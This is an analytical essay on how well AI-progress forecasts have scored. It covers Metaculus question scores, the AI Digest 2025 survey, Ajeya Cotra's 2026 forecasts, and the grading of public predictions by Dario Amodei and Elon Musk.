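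Dillon's binary score is better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, but that baseline is easy to beat when most of the answers are "no". Always forecasting 27%, the share that came true, would have scored 0.196 and beaten the community. This second baseline is a little unfair because nobody could have known that share in advance, but it suggests that the community was not very good at telling which developments would happen.

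### Close to a coin flip?

In March 2023, *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reported an average Brier score of 0.237 for the site's "Artificial intelligence" category, compared with 0.126 for all questions. The post described the AI forecasts as close to random. The same author followed up a month later. Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors*, added other AI categories, a second scoring time and a harder baseline. All the scores below are Brier scores for binary questions:

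| Questions | Number | Community, averaged over time | Community, 10% of the way through | Metaculus Prediction, averaged over time | Grilo's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Artificial intelligence" | 46 | 0.234 | 0.248 | 0.175 | 0.271 |
| "AI and Machine Learning" | 45 | 0.210 | 0.229 | 0.166 | 0.248 |
| Any AI category | 64 | 0.210 | 0.226 | 0.160 | 0.248 |
| All subjects | 1,735 | 0.127 | 0.160 | 0.122 | 0.247 |

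The site's AI score therefore ranges from 0.160 to 0.248, depending on which column and row are used. The two main categories have similar names and share many questions, but their scores differ by 0.024. A difference that small means little with so few questions. If the community's forecasts are typically 20 percentage points away from 50%, and the 46 questions are unrelated, the gap between the community's score and the score from always forecasting 50% has a standard deviation of up to 0.03 (0.2 divided by the square root of 46).

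The score depends as much on when forecasts are scored as on the question category. A reader of the March post checked Metaculus's track-record page and found a score of 0.092 for all questions, not the post's 0.126. The page scored forecasts at resolution by default, while the post had averaged them over time.

Grilo's baseline predicts from the results of earlier questions in the same categories. If y of n earlier questions resolved "yes", it gives the next one a probability of (y + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. It never changes its forecast, while the community can react to news for months, so the column for 10% of the way through each question is the fairer comparison. There, the community's lead on AI questions is 0.022 instead of 0.038. The baseline also covers slightly fewer questions. It is also a weak benchmark, since it did no better than predicting 50% every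 time, probably because many categories had few earlier questions.

Forecasts that score 0.210 can be well worth having. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who said either 70% or 30% on every question would get that score. Grilo points out that a person would also get it by giving 54% to the right answer every time, a comparison that makes the score sound nearly worthless.

### Metaculus's reply

Metaculus answered in May 2023 with an analysis of 152 resolved questions, 64 binary and 88 numerical, from four AI categories. It reported a time-averaged Brier score of 0.207 for the community prediction on the binary questions. It argued that the 0.237 figure came from a small subset and that 0.207 was far from chance, since random probabilities would average 0.33.

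The reply also pointed out that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse than 0.207, on average, on questions whose true probability lies between about 30% and 70%. It included a simulation of the 64 questions that treated the community's average forecast for each as its true probability. The simulated score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the record is consistent with perfect calibration.

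They took this as a reason to reject the phrase "near chance", but forecasts can be well calibrated even if the forecaster doesn't know which events are more likely. The comparison with a constant 50% is also less decisive than the reply suggests. The gap was 0.043, and the earlier calculation, repeated for 64 questions, gives it a standard deviation of up to 0.025. The community probably did better than a constant 50% would have, but the binary questions alone don't quite prove it.

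The community did much worse on AI than on the site's other subjects. Metaculus suspects that AI questions are harder, which could be true. A different mix of "yes" and "no" answers doesn't seem to explain the gap, since Grilo's baseline scored almost the same on AI questions as on all questions.

### Adding the numerical questions

For numerical questions the reply used the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which treats a forecast of a number as a series of yes-or-no forecasts, one for every possible threshold ("revenue will be at most $50 billion", "at most $51 billion" and so on), and averages their Brier scores across the question's range. Suppose the range is $0 to $100 billion, a forecaster is certain of $60 billion, and the answer is $75 billion. The forecaster is completely wrong about every threshold between $60 billion and $75 billion, which is 15% of the range, and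 right about the rest, so the score is 0.15.

| | Binary (Brier) | Numerical (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The baseline for numerical questions spreads the probability evenly over the range. The community's penalty was 17% lower than the baseline's on binary questions and 44% lower on numerical ones. Metaculus concluded that forecasters did better on numerical questions, and that there was less than a 0.1% chance that luck explained their lead over the numerical baseline.

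This is stronger evidence of skill than the binary result, but the size of the lead depends on the ranges question writers chose. In the revenue example, a flat forecast scores 0.146, slightly better than the confident guess of $60 billion. If the writer had set the range at $0 to $200 billion, the same guess would score 0.075 and beat the flat forecast's 0.099, even though the forecaster knows no more. A badly overconfident community can also beat a flat forecast, so the reply doesn't contradict Dillon's finding about narrow ranges.

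Metaculus sensibly reported binary and numerical questions separately. Averaging all 152 scores together would be misleading because most are for numerical questions, on which even the flat forecast scores 0.172. The combined average would be 0.143, which looks close to the 0.127 for binary questions on all subjects.

The Metaculus Prediction beat the community on binary questions but did worse on numerical ones. One of the reply's authors explained in a comment below it that the community had been overconfident on the numerical questions with the worst scores, and that extremising made this worse. The Metaculus Prediction trailed more clearly on the log score.

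### Too optimistic or too pessimistic about progress?

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI forecasts from Metaculus, with prize money. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, used those 69 to test whether forecasters systematically expected too much or too little progress.

For each question, Prieto looked up where the true answer fell in the forecast distribution. If the forecast gave a 90% chance of a lower number, the answer was at the 90th percentile. He reversed the scale where a lower number meant faster progress. An even spread of percentiles means no bias, and a cluster near the top means progress was faster than expected.

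Across all the questions the answers were spread evenly enough to show no bias. Splitting them by subject changed that:

| Subject | What forecasters did |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Expected too little progress |
| Computing power | Expected too much |
| Number of new AI papers | Expected too much |
| Economic indicators, such as technology companies' market value | Expected slightly too much, but possibly by chance |

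The errors had cancelled out, so whether the community looks too optimistic depends on how many questions of each kind the organisers happened to write. Some of the questions were also only loosely connected to AI. Several on computing power concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which scientists mostly use for simulations. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend largely on conference deadlines. Of the four kinds of question, those on benchmarks are closest to what AI systems can do, so the first row deserves the most weight. It also fits the later expert panels, whose forecasts of benchmark scores were mostly too low. However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast in a later survey was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research.

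This helps explain why Dillon found the opposite. His binary questions asked whether a particular development would happen within a few months, and people can underestimate how high the best score will be in two years while overestimating how many announcements will come by the summer.

Prieto judged that the community's forecasts were only slightly more accurate than chance. He used a log score on which higher is better and a flat forecast gets zero. The community averaged 0.70 on AI questions, compared with 2.17 on all numerical questions on the site. If the scores use natural logarithms, as Metaculus's do now, forecasters typically put about twice as much probability around the right answer as a flat forecast would on AI questions, and almost nine times as much across all numerical questions.

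Prieto scored the forecasts as they stood when each question closed, which makes that comparison harsh. Some tournament questions closed about two years before the answer came, so forecasters still had to predict two years of progress. An ordinary Metaculus question can stay open until an hour before its resolution date, when forecasters may already have read the answer. Top forecasters and AI safety experts did better in an earlier Metaculus tournament, averaging 1.77, but on only 11 numerical questions.

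The prize money may not have helped much with the long-range questions. According to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress*, participants had to answer them to qualify for a prize, but their accuracy on those questions didn't affect their ranking, so they had no financial reason to think hard about their answers. Even so, Prieto found no sign that accuracy fell as the gap between a question's close and its resolution grew. Accuracy also didn't improve with the number of forecasters, but every question had at least 25, and extra people may add little beyond that.

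### Since 2023

Nobody appears to have published a newer score for Metaculus's AI questions alone. Metaculus has shifted its focus to forecasts made by AI systems, including the contests between professionals and bots. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) collects 11 Metaculus analyses from October 2024 to May 2026, all about AI systems' forecasts.

The most recent figures cover all subjects. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a community Brier score of 0.084 on 568 binary questions and 0.100 on a subset of 414. Both are lower than the 0.127 in Grilo's table, but this doesn't show that forecasters have improved, because the questions are different and scoring forecasts at a different time can change the figure by more than 0.03. The new figures are even weaker evidence about AI questions, on which the community's score in 2023 was much worse than its overall score.

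The old AI figures are also a poor guide to how the community would do now. Most of the tournament forecasts came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 or soon after, and forecasters have since had several years of fast progress to learn from. Metaculus no longer issues the Metaculus Prediction, which had the best binary score in both Grilo's table and the site's reply. Some early forecasts may never have been graded. The person who wrote many of the AI questions told Dillon in 2021 that he would resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but 18 months later he had not done so.

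## The AI Digest survey: 421 forecasters and eleven questions

Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, which makes them hard to compare. AI Digest, a project of the US charity Sage, mostly avoided this problem by asking everyone who took its survey the same eleven questions about the end of 2025. After filtering, the survey had 421 respondents. They could skip questions, but between 317 and 380 of them answered each of the seven numerical questions. Each question still had only one outcome, however many people answered it.

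### Who took part

AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through X and its own newsletter, and kept the survey open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland recall in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) that people were then debating whether the returns from scaling up AI models were running out.

According to Epoch AI, 73% of the respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected *high-level machine intelligence* by 2030, meaning machines that do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. As a group, the respondents therefore expected unusually fast progress. Where their forecasts were too low, most other people's would probably have been even lower.

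### The forecasts and the outcomes

Five questions asked for the best score any AI system would reach on a benchmark. The sixth asked for the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The seventh asked what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem in a Gallup poll.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
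|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple office tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
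| Public concern | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The other four questions were about the risk levels, from low to critical, that OpenAI assigns to its models. Respondents gave the probability that each level would rise.

| Risk | Change in question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
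| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Annulled |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 20 points too low on Cybench, and about half the true figure on revenue. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents had left for Cybench. Many thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test, because these would invite scrutiny. Others called the test hard without looking at how fast scores had been rising.

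On public concern, the median forecast missed by almost 1.4 percentage points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by about 0.2. Epoch AI suspects that many people just picked a small round number.

Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks and had mixed results on risks and real-world effects. That describes 2025 accurately, but only two questions were about effects outside the AI companies' own tests and risk reports, and the forecasters erred in opposite directions on those two. That is too little evidence to conclude that people are generally worse at forecasting real-world effects than benchmarks.

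### How two wrong medians made a right one

On 20 December 2024, three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced its o3 model. The best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to 24%, which was higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 from people who had already answered. Their median turned out to be about 30 points too low. People who answered after the announcement overreacted slightly, and their median was about ten points too high.

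The combined median of 40% was almost exactly right because it mixed the two groups. If AI Digest had closed the survey before Christmas, or opened it at New Year, the median forecast for FrontierMath would have missed.

The announcement may also help explain why forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Some respondents started from o3's reported 71.7% and reasoned that scores that reach that level usually keep rising to about 90%. But Binksmith and colleagues say that o3 had five attempts at each problem, whereas the survey's rules allowed one, so the figure didn't count. Under those rules, the best score in December was 62%. The forecast in *AI 2027* was also too high, as the AI Futures Project noted when it graded the scenario. Both forecasts were for the same test in the same year, so their errors are largely the same one.

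More forecasters would not have fixed errors that everyone shared. In early 2025, Metaculus hosted the same questions, with eight to 15 forecasters on each. Its eight revenue forecasters predicted $16.3 billion, almost the same as the prediction from the survey's 317 respondents. The Metaculus groups did better than the survey on Cybench (70.3%) and OSWorld (70.8%) but much worse on FrontierMath, where they predicted 65.7%.

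### An outdated revenue figure

AI Digest gave respondents the latest revenue figures it had, which totaled $4.7 billion. That included $3.6 billion for OpenAI, a figure from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion.

The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure in the survey. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion would have given a median of about $22 billion, so the old figure accounts for roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth. Revenue rose by a factor of about 4.8 during the year, while in many of the explanations respondents assumed that it would double or triple.

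Some people may instead have forecast total revenue for 2025, which would be lower than December's revenue times 12. Of the 33 explanations for this question, nine clearly referred to the annualised figure, two clearly referred to the full year, and 22 were too vague to tell. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who took part, first blamed her forecast of $17 billion on misreading the question, since total revenue for 2025 was close to that. She then realised that she had probably multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth rate.

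### Deciding what had happened

Several of the outcomes in the tables depended on decisions that the question writers hadn't foreseen.

OSWorld changed while the forecasts were open. Its maintainers replaced or altered most of the tasks in July 2025 and have since edited the instructions for another tenth. About 10% of the tasks also use live web pages, which can change. The scores of 24.5% at the start of the year and 72.6% at the end therefore come from different tests. Human students scored 72.4% on the original version, so the 72.6% does not show that AI had overtaken them. The year-end score was also revised from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI had published its analysis. A question writer can avoid a change of test by naming a fixed version of the benchmark, as AI Digest did for Cybench, but this fails if nobody still runs that version.

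Even when a benchmark has a fixed list of tasks, a reported score may not cover all of them. The RE-Bench question specified the original seven tasks, but the final score of 1.13, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, covers only five. If the model had averaged 0.7 on the other two, its overall score would have been 1.01, and if it had averaged 1.5, the score would have been 1.24. Nobody had tested some of the strongest models of late 2025 on RE-Bench, so the closeness of the 1.1 forecast to 1.13 is only weak evidence that the forecast was accurate. Missing results made little difference for Cybench. Anthropic ran 39 of the 40 tasks and its model solved 32, so including the missing task would have made the score either 80% or 82.5%.

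OpenAI measured the 24% FrontierMath score itself, but the outcome was based on Epoch AI's tests, where o3's best result was 18.7%. Anyone who took 24% as the starting point therefore underestimated how much scores still had to rise.

In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote the framework that the risk questions relied on. It dropped persuasion, so AI Digest had to annul that question. It also replaced the CBRN category with one for biological and chemical risks only. In May, Binksmith and colleagues wrote that the CBRN question would also end without a clear answer, but by the end of the year they had resolved it "yes". According to Epoch AI, they did so because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old standard of giving meaningful help to people with basic training. That is a reasonable reading of the question's purpose, but the question was whether OpenAI would report a "high" score in the CBRN category, which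 no longer existed.

The decision matters a lot because there were so few questions. With CBRN counted as a "yes", the median forecasts on the three scored risk questions have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time. Without it, the average is 0.14.

### Nine hundred intervals and seven outcomes

Respondents could add an 80% interval to each numerical forecast, and between 35% and 39% of those who answered gave a usable one. If people are well calibrated, 80% of such intervals should contain the truth in the long run. Statisticians call the share that actually does so the coverage. Epoch AI reports these figures:

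| Question | Intervals | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| Combined revenue | 111 | 57.7% |

Altogether, 77.5% of the 906 intervals contained the true value. If they were independent, the margin of error would be under three percentage points, and the respondents would look very well calibrated. But the 111 revenue intervals were all scored against the same number, $30.4 billion. If all 111 people had studied the same evidence and written down the same perfectly calibrated interval, the coverage would have been either 100% or 0%. So the 57.7% coverage for revenue could mean that people were overconfident, or that 2025 was one of the surprising years that 80% intervals are supposed to miss.

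Treating each question as one observation is safer. The seven coverage rates average 76.7%, and their spread implies a margin of about ten points either way, even if the seven outcomes were unrelated. The true rate for forecasters like these could be from about 67% to 87%, which is consistent with either good calibration or a fair amount of overconfidence. The OSWorld figure may also need correcting, because the appendix to Epoch AI's analysis still uses the old outcome of 66.3%.

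The evidence is even weaker for a single person. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 80% intervals for seven unrelated questions will capture all seven outcomes 21% of the time and four or fewer 15% of the time.

### Did people with short timelines forecast better?

Epoch AI split the respondents into those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and those who expected it later, then compared their scores on the five benchmarks. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. The earlier group averaged −0.014 and the later group +0.059. If the two groups were equal, a gap at least that large would arise 39% of the time (p = 0.39).

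That p-value implies a 95% interval for the gap from about 0.09 in favour of the short-timeline group to 0.24 in favour of the other. On these five outcomes, any difference between the groups was small compared with the differences between individuals. The test accounts for chance in who took the survey but not in how 2025 turned out, so it can't show how the groups would compare in another year. People with short timelines tended to forecast higher scores, which would have helped them on Cybench and hurt them on SWE-bench Verified, so one more strong coding model in December could have changed which group did better.

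AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that the world is "naively" on track for machine intelligence in 2030, since that was the respondents' median date and they were about right on benchmarks. But respondents who expected a later date were just as accurate, so the same argument would support their dates too. Those who expect earlier and later dates may also disagree about something that benchmarks can't settle. Epoch AI's example is Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who disagree about how well benchmark scores measure progress towards replacing human workers. They could make identical forecasts for FrontierMath and still differ by decades in their other forecasts.

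### Third place, and a new set of forecasts

AI Digest's leaderboard ranks 413 people, 138 of whom answered before the o3 announcement and 275 afterwards. The later group had more information, so the organisers also ranked each group separately. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st overall but eighth among those who answered early. Lifland stayed anonymous because he was in charge of judging the outcomes and choosing the scoring method.

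Cotra came third, despite answering a week before the announcement. But in a review on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she writes that she was too optimistic about almost every benchmark except FrontierMath and "completely bombed" the revenue question. The revenue error barely hurt her ranking because most people made the same one. Luck probably also contributed to her place, since there were so few questions and so many entrants.

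Her forecasts for the end of 2026, published that January, are more informative than the rank because they include ranges:

| Quantity | Value in January | Median forecast | 20th to 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest software task done with 50% reliability (METR) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60 billion to $300 billion |
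| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 1% | 2% | 1% to 7% |
| Optimists about AI minus pessimists | +4.4 points | +4 points | −10 to +8 points |

She described the revenue forecast as roughly a fivefold increase, although $110 billion is 3.6 times $30.5 billion. The median will probably be too low, since Anthropic alone had reached about $65 billion by September, according to Todd. She also expected a FrontierMath score of about 80%, which AI systems had passed by September.

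In March, seven weeks after making her forecast of 24 hours for software tasks, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that it was already much too conservative. METR, where she now works, had estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take a person 12 hours half the time. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

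METR may be unable to determine which guess was closer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Cotra had partly allowed for this in January by putting "too long for METR to measure accurately" at the 80th percentile of her forecast. A grader could therefore count an unmeasurable result as a very high one instead of annulling the forecast. In the March post on Planned Obsolescence, she also points out that a month-long software project is often a bundle of shorter tasks that several people could do at once, so METR's measure, the hours one person would need, may stop being a good guide to how hard a project is.

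### Ten claims, five months early

Cotra also made ten claims about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026. In each of five areas she chose an easier task, which she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives her verdicts as of 13 August:

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Verdict | Harder task (20%) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
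| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not yet |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not yet |
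| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper good enough for a top journal | Ambiguous |

The Olympiad verdict is the easiest to accept, because several AI systems got perfect scores in July. The journal paper is the hardest to judge. According to Todd, AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions by August and hundreds by October. But several people told Cotra that the systems couldn't yet explain their results well enough to write the paper. Although the claim literally requires the paper, Cotra had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, and decided that AI had met the claim "in spirit".

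It may be that nobody has seriously tried to have an AI organise the birthday party, so grading that claim means guessing what would happen if someone did. Cotra used two AI models to help with the grading. Claude Fable answered that an AI had probably organised such a party without anyone reporting it, and GPT Sol disagreed. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer but left the claim as unclear. Fable also accepted the claim about the four-minute film at first, but when Cotra asked for examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

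In January, one claim compared AI with "a top player" of *Slay the Spire 2*, but the August version specifies a top player with 50 hours of practice, which is easier to match. The change did not affect the result, because the best AI player she found won none of its 21 games at a slightly raised difficulty level.

If AI completes all five easier tasks and none of the harder ones by the end of December, Cotra's Brier score will be 0.04. If instead the party and the short film fail and the journal paper counts, it will be 0.22. Someone whose 80% and 20% forecasts were perfectly calibrated would expect 0.16. Each disputed verdict moves the score by 0.06, so the final score will depend heavily on how she interprets her own wording.

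Cotra's impression is that AI is reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she predicted. She is cautious about what that means for her more extreme forecasts, such as a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year. She chose the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. The automation forecast would also be hard to grade, because she defined it by how much the leading company would slow down if it fired all its technical staff.

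### The 2026 survey

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project have run the survey again, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. The AI Futures Project announced the survey on 17 January 2026, and it closed on 25 January. This window was shorter than the previous one, so a new model was less likely to divide respondents into those who answered before it and those who answered after, as o3 did. Neither organisation appears to have published the median forecasts, and the questions remain open until the end of 2026. Once AI Digest has resolved them, it could check whether people who ranked highly in 2025 did so again.

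## Statements by company leaders and researchers, collected by others

Respondents to AI Digest's survey had read the questions and knew that someone would grade their answers. A chief executive giving an interview usually hasn't agreed to be graded and may not think of a remark as a forecast. Yet such remarks often reach far more people than a survey does. To score one, someone else has to notice it, decide what it predicted and check it later. These decisions can affect the verdict as much as the speaker's foresight does.

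### The LessWrong collections

Jessica Taylor has compiled a yearly list of other people's AI predictions on LessWrong since 2023. *2023 in AI predictions* explains that Taylor sets an email reminder for the day a prediction falls due, and the post is largely a list of that year's reminders. *2025 in AI predictions* calls its entries a "convenience sample" and favours specific claims about the near future, because Taylor can grade those soonest.

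Most entries are direct quotations, but Taylor often supplied the dates. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asked when the last human was born who would grow up to be employable at intellectual work, and suggested 2016 or 2020. Taylor added 18 years to the first date and 14 to the second, and filed the quotation under December 2034. Taylor also warns that some entries describe other people's opinions, which the speaker may not share. In one of these, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that "everyone" had cut their forecasts to three to five years.

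Twelve predictions had fallen due by the 2025 edition. Taylor graded them in a line or two each, and one was Taylor's own. This is a count of the verdicts, with "mostly false" and "likely false" included under false:

| What the person predicted | Due | Correct | Partly correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI would achieve or change something | 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| AI would fall short of something | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
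| **All** | **12** | **1** | **1** | **10** |

Gary Marcus made the correct prediction, that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks he had listed for a bet. Two more predictions, from the 2023 list, came due in 2024, and the people who made them conceded that both were wrong.

One hit in 12 is a rate of 8%, with a 95% range of roughly 0% to 38%. But that range assumes a random sample, and Taylor acknowledges that people who make striking near-term predictions tend to expect fast progress. The "false" column also includes both near misses and large errors. One person predicted that a freely downloadable model as good as OpenAI's o3 would exist by the third quarter of 2025, and one arrived in the fourth. Another predicted a score of 75% on a very hard exam for AI systems, but the best model scored 37.2%.

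Only one of the 12 people gave a probability. He thought it 60% likely that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.36.

A reader of the 2023 list objected that it left out predictions of slow progress, which many people were also making. Taylor replied that these didn't stand out because slow progress seemed like the default, and added several. Leaving out such predictions affects the hit rate. If Taylor had also collected ten statements from 2024 that AI would not outthink every human or replace half of all office workers in 2025, the hit rate for that year would have been around 50%.

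### Dario Amodei and 90% of the code

On 10 March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a question about jobs (transcript: Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He said we were not far from a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", adding, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He said that in twelve months we "may" be in a world where AI writes "essentially all of the code", but that programmers would still have to decide what to build and how to design it.

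The 12-month claim can't be scored, because "may" is compatible with almost any probability. The 90% claim has a threshold and a deadline, 10 September 2025 at the latest, but he didn't specify whose code he meant or what counts as code.

If Amodei meant everyone's code, he was almost certainly wrong. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study in *Science*, used a classifier to detect AI-written Python functions in the work of about 160,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, and estimated that AI wrote 29% of those in the United States. The abstract uses the word "currently", but the data end in early 2025, according to the Complexity Science Hub, an institute involved in the research. The estimate therefore doesn't cover the six months after Amodei spoke, but a rise from 29% to 90% in that time would have been hard to miss. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say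 AI now writes 100% of their code*, reports that the share at Microsoft was about 30% in April 2025.

The other obvious reading is that he meant Anthropic, where people had the best access to its models and a reason to show them off. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, graded that version a little over seven months after the forecast, drawing partly on private conversations with employees. It estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the code merged into the company's shared software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later gave an official figure of more than 80% for May 2026.

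| Whose code, and which code | Share written by AI | Verdict at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | about 29% in the US in early 2025 (Python on GitHub) | Almost certainly false |
| Anthropic's merged code | about 50% in October 2025 | False |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | nearer 90% than 50% in October 2025 | Unclear |
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | about 90% in October 2025 | Probably true |

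Amodei has defended the forecast several times. In September 2025 he said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, though only the highest figure would make his forecast correct. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of its customers. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly".

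Amodei gave his best defence in early 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel titled *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that his prediction had come true "at least at some places", and that lines of code were "a very weak criterion". He also distinguished it from the claim that companies would need 90% fewer engineers, which people had taken him to mean. He is right that the claims are different, and the transcript of his prediction shows that he said in the same answer that programmers would still be needed for a while. But this distinction doesn't show that the share of code reached 90% by September.

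A better argument for Amodei is that, although he missed his deadline, his forecast was about as accurate as a forecast of no change. Anthropic puts the AI-written share of its merged code in the low single digits before February 2025. If that share had reached about 50% by October, his forecast of 90% was about 40 points too high, while a forecast of no change would have been more than 45 points too low.

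A fair verdict is that he was right about the direction but wrong on any reading a listener in March 2025 would likely have adopted. *2025 in AI predictions* also marks the claim "false in the relevant sense", but on the grounds that the number of lines is not a relevant metric. That reason seems too harsh, because lines are the most natural measure of how much code AI writes, even if they may be a poor measure of productivity.

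Redwood Research also tried to assign a probability to Amodei's prediction. If "three to six months" meant a median of four and a half, he might have given about a 65% chance of success within six months, which would give him a Brier score of 0.42 and a log score of 1.05. The grader chose that 65%, though, and if "I think" meant 55%, the Brier score would be 0.30. In the same post, Redwood guessed that reaching 90% would take nine to 15 months. Anthropic's figure of "more than 80%" came in the fourteenth month, so that forecast may have been too early as well.

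### Elon Musk and a million robotaxis

In April 2019 Elon Musk told investors at a Tesla event that "next year for sure" the company would have over a million robotaxis on the road. He expected regulators to approve the cars somewhere, though not everywhere. His deadline was the end of 2020, and because he said "for sure", there was no hedge that someone collecting the prediction could leave out.

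At the end of 2020, no Tesla was carrying passengers without a driver. A small group of customers had test software that could steer through city streets, but they had to watch the road. Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with a few cars and an employee in each passenger seat.

The grader still has to decide what counts as a robotaxi. Musk described the fleet as cars customers already owned, which a software update would turn into robotaxis. On that reading, the million referred to cars with suitable hardware, and Tesla had built more than a million since late 2016, when it began advertising that its new cars had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves. The prediction fails even on this reading, the most generous one. The update didn't come in 2020, and in January 2025 Musk conceded that owners who had paid for self-driving would need a newer computer than the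 one Tesla fitted from 2019.

At the event, Musk admitted that he was sometimes late but insisted that he got things done. A grader could take this into account by recording the delay, which was four and a half years for a service of any kind and is still growing for a million cars. But this defence doesn't excuse his confidence. If "for sure" means 99%, the log penalty for being wrong is 4.6, compared with 0.69 for someone who said 50%.

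His statements about AI in general are harder to grade. In 2024 he wrote that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human the next year. Taylor marked this "mostly false" but noted that it was hard to judge because AI systems were already better than most people at some things and worse than children at others. The best defence of the prediction is that "probably" could mean as little as 51%, which would give him a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

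### What happens to a remark on its way to the grader

Some reports of Amodei's forecast soon dropped its hedges. Fortune (2025) reported that within three to six months AI "will be writing 90% of all the code produced". That drops "I think" and takes him to mean everyone's code, the reading least favourable to him. A photo caption had Amodei saying that AI "will" be writing all code in a year's time, although the article quoted his "may" correctly. Entrepreneur also changed "may" to "will", but printed the original sentence lower down. By the following January, Fortune (2026) gave the deadline as six to nine months, which would have given him until December. Even *2025 in AI predictions* quotes him without "I think".

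A grader who works from headlines scores the headline writer's wording instead of the speaker's prediction. This distorts scores most under a proper scoring rule. Someone who thinks an event is 40% likely, and says it may happen, should receive a Brier penalty of 0.16 if it doesn't. If a journalist reports that the event "will" happen and the grader reads that as certainty, the penalty becomes 1.

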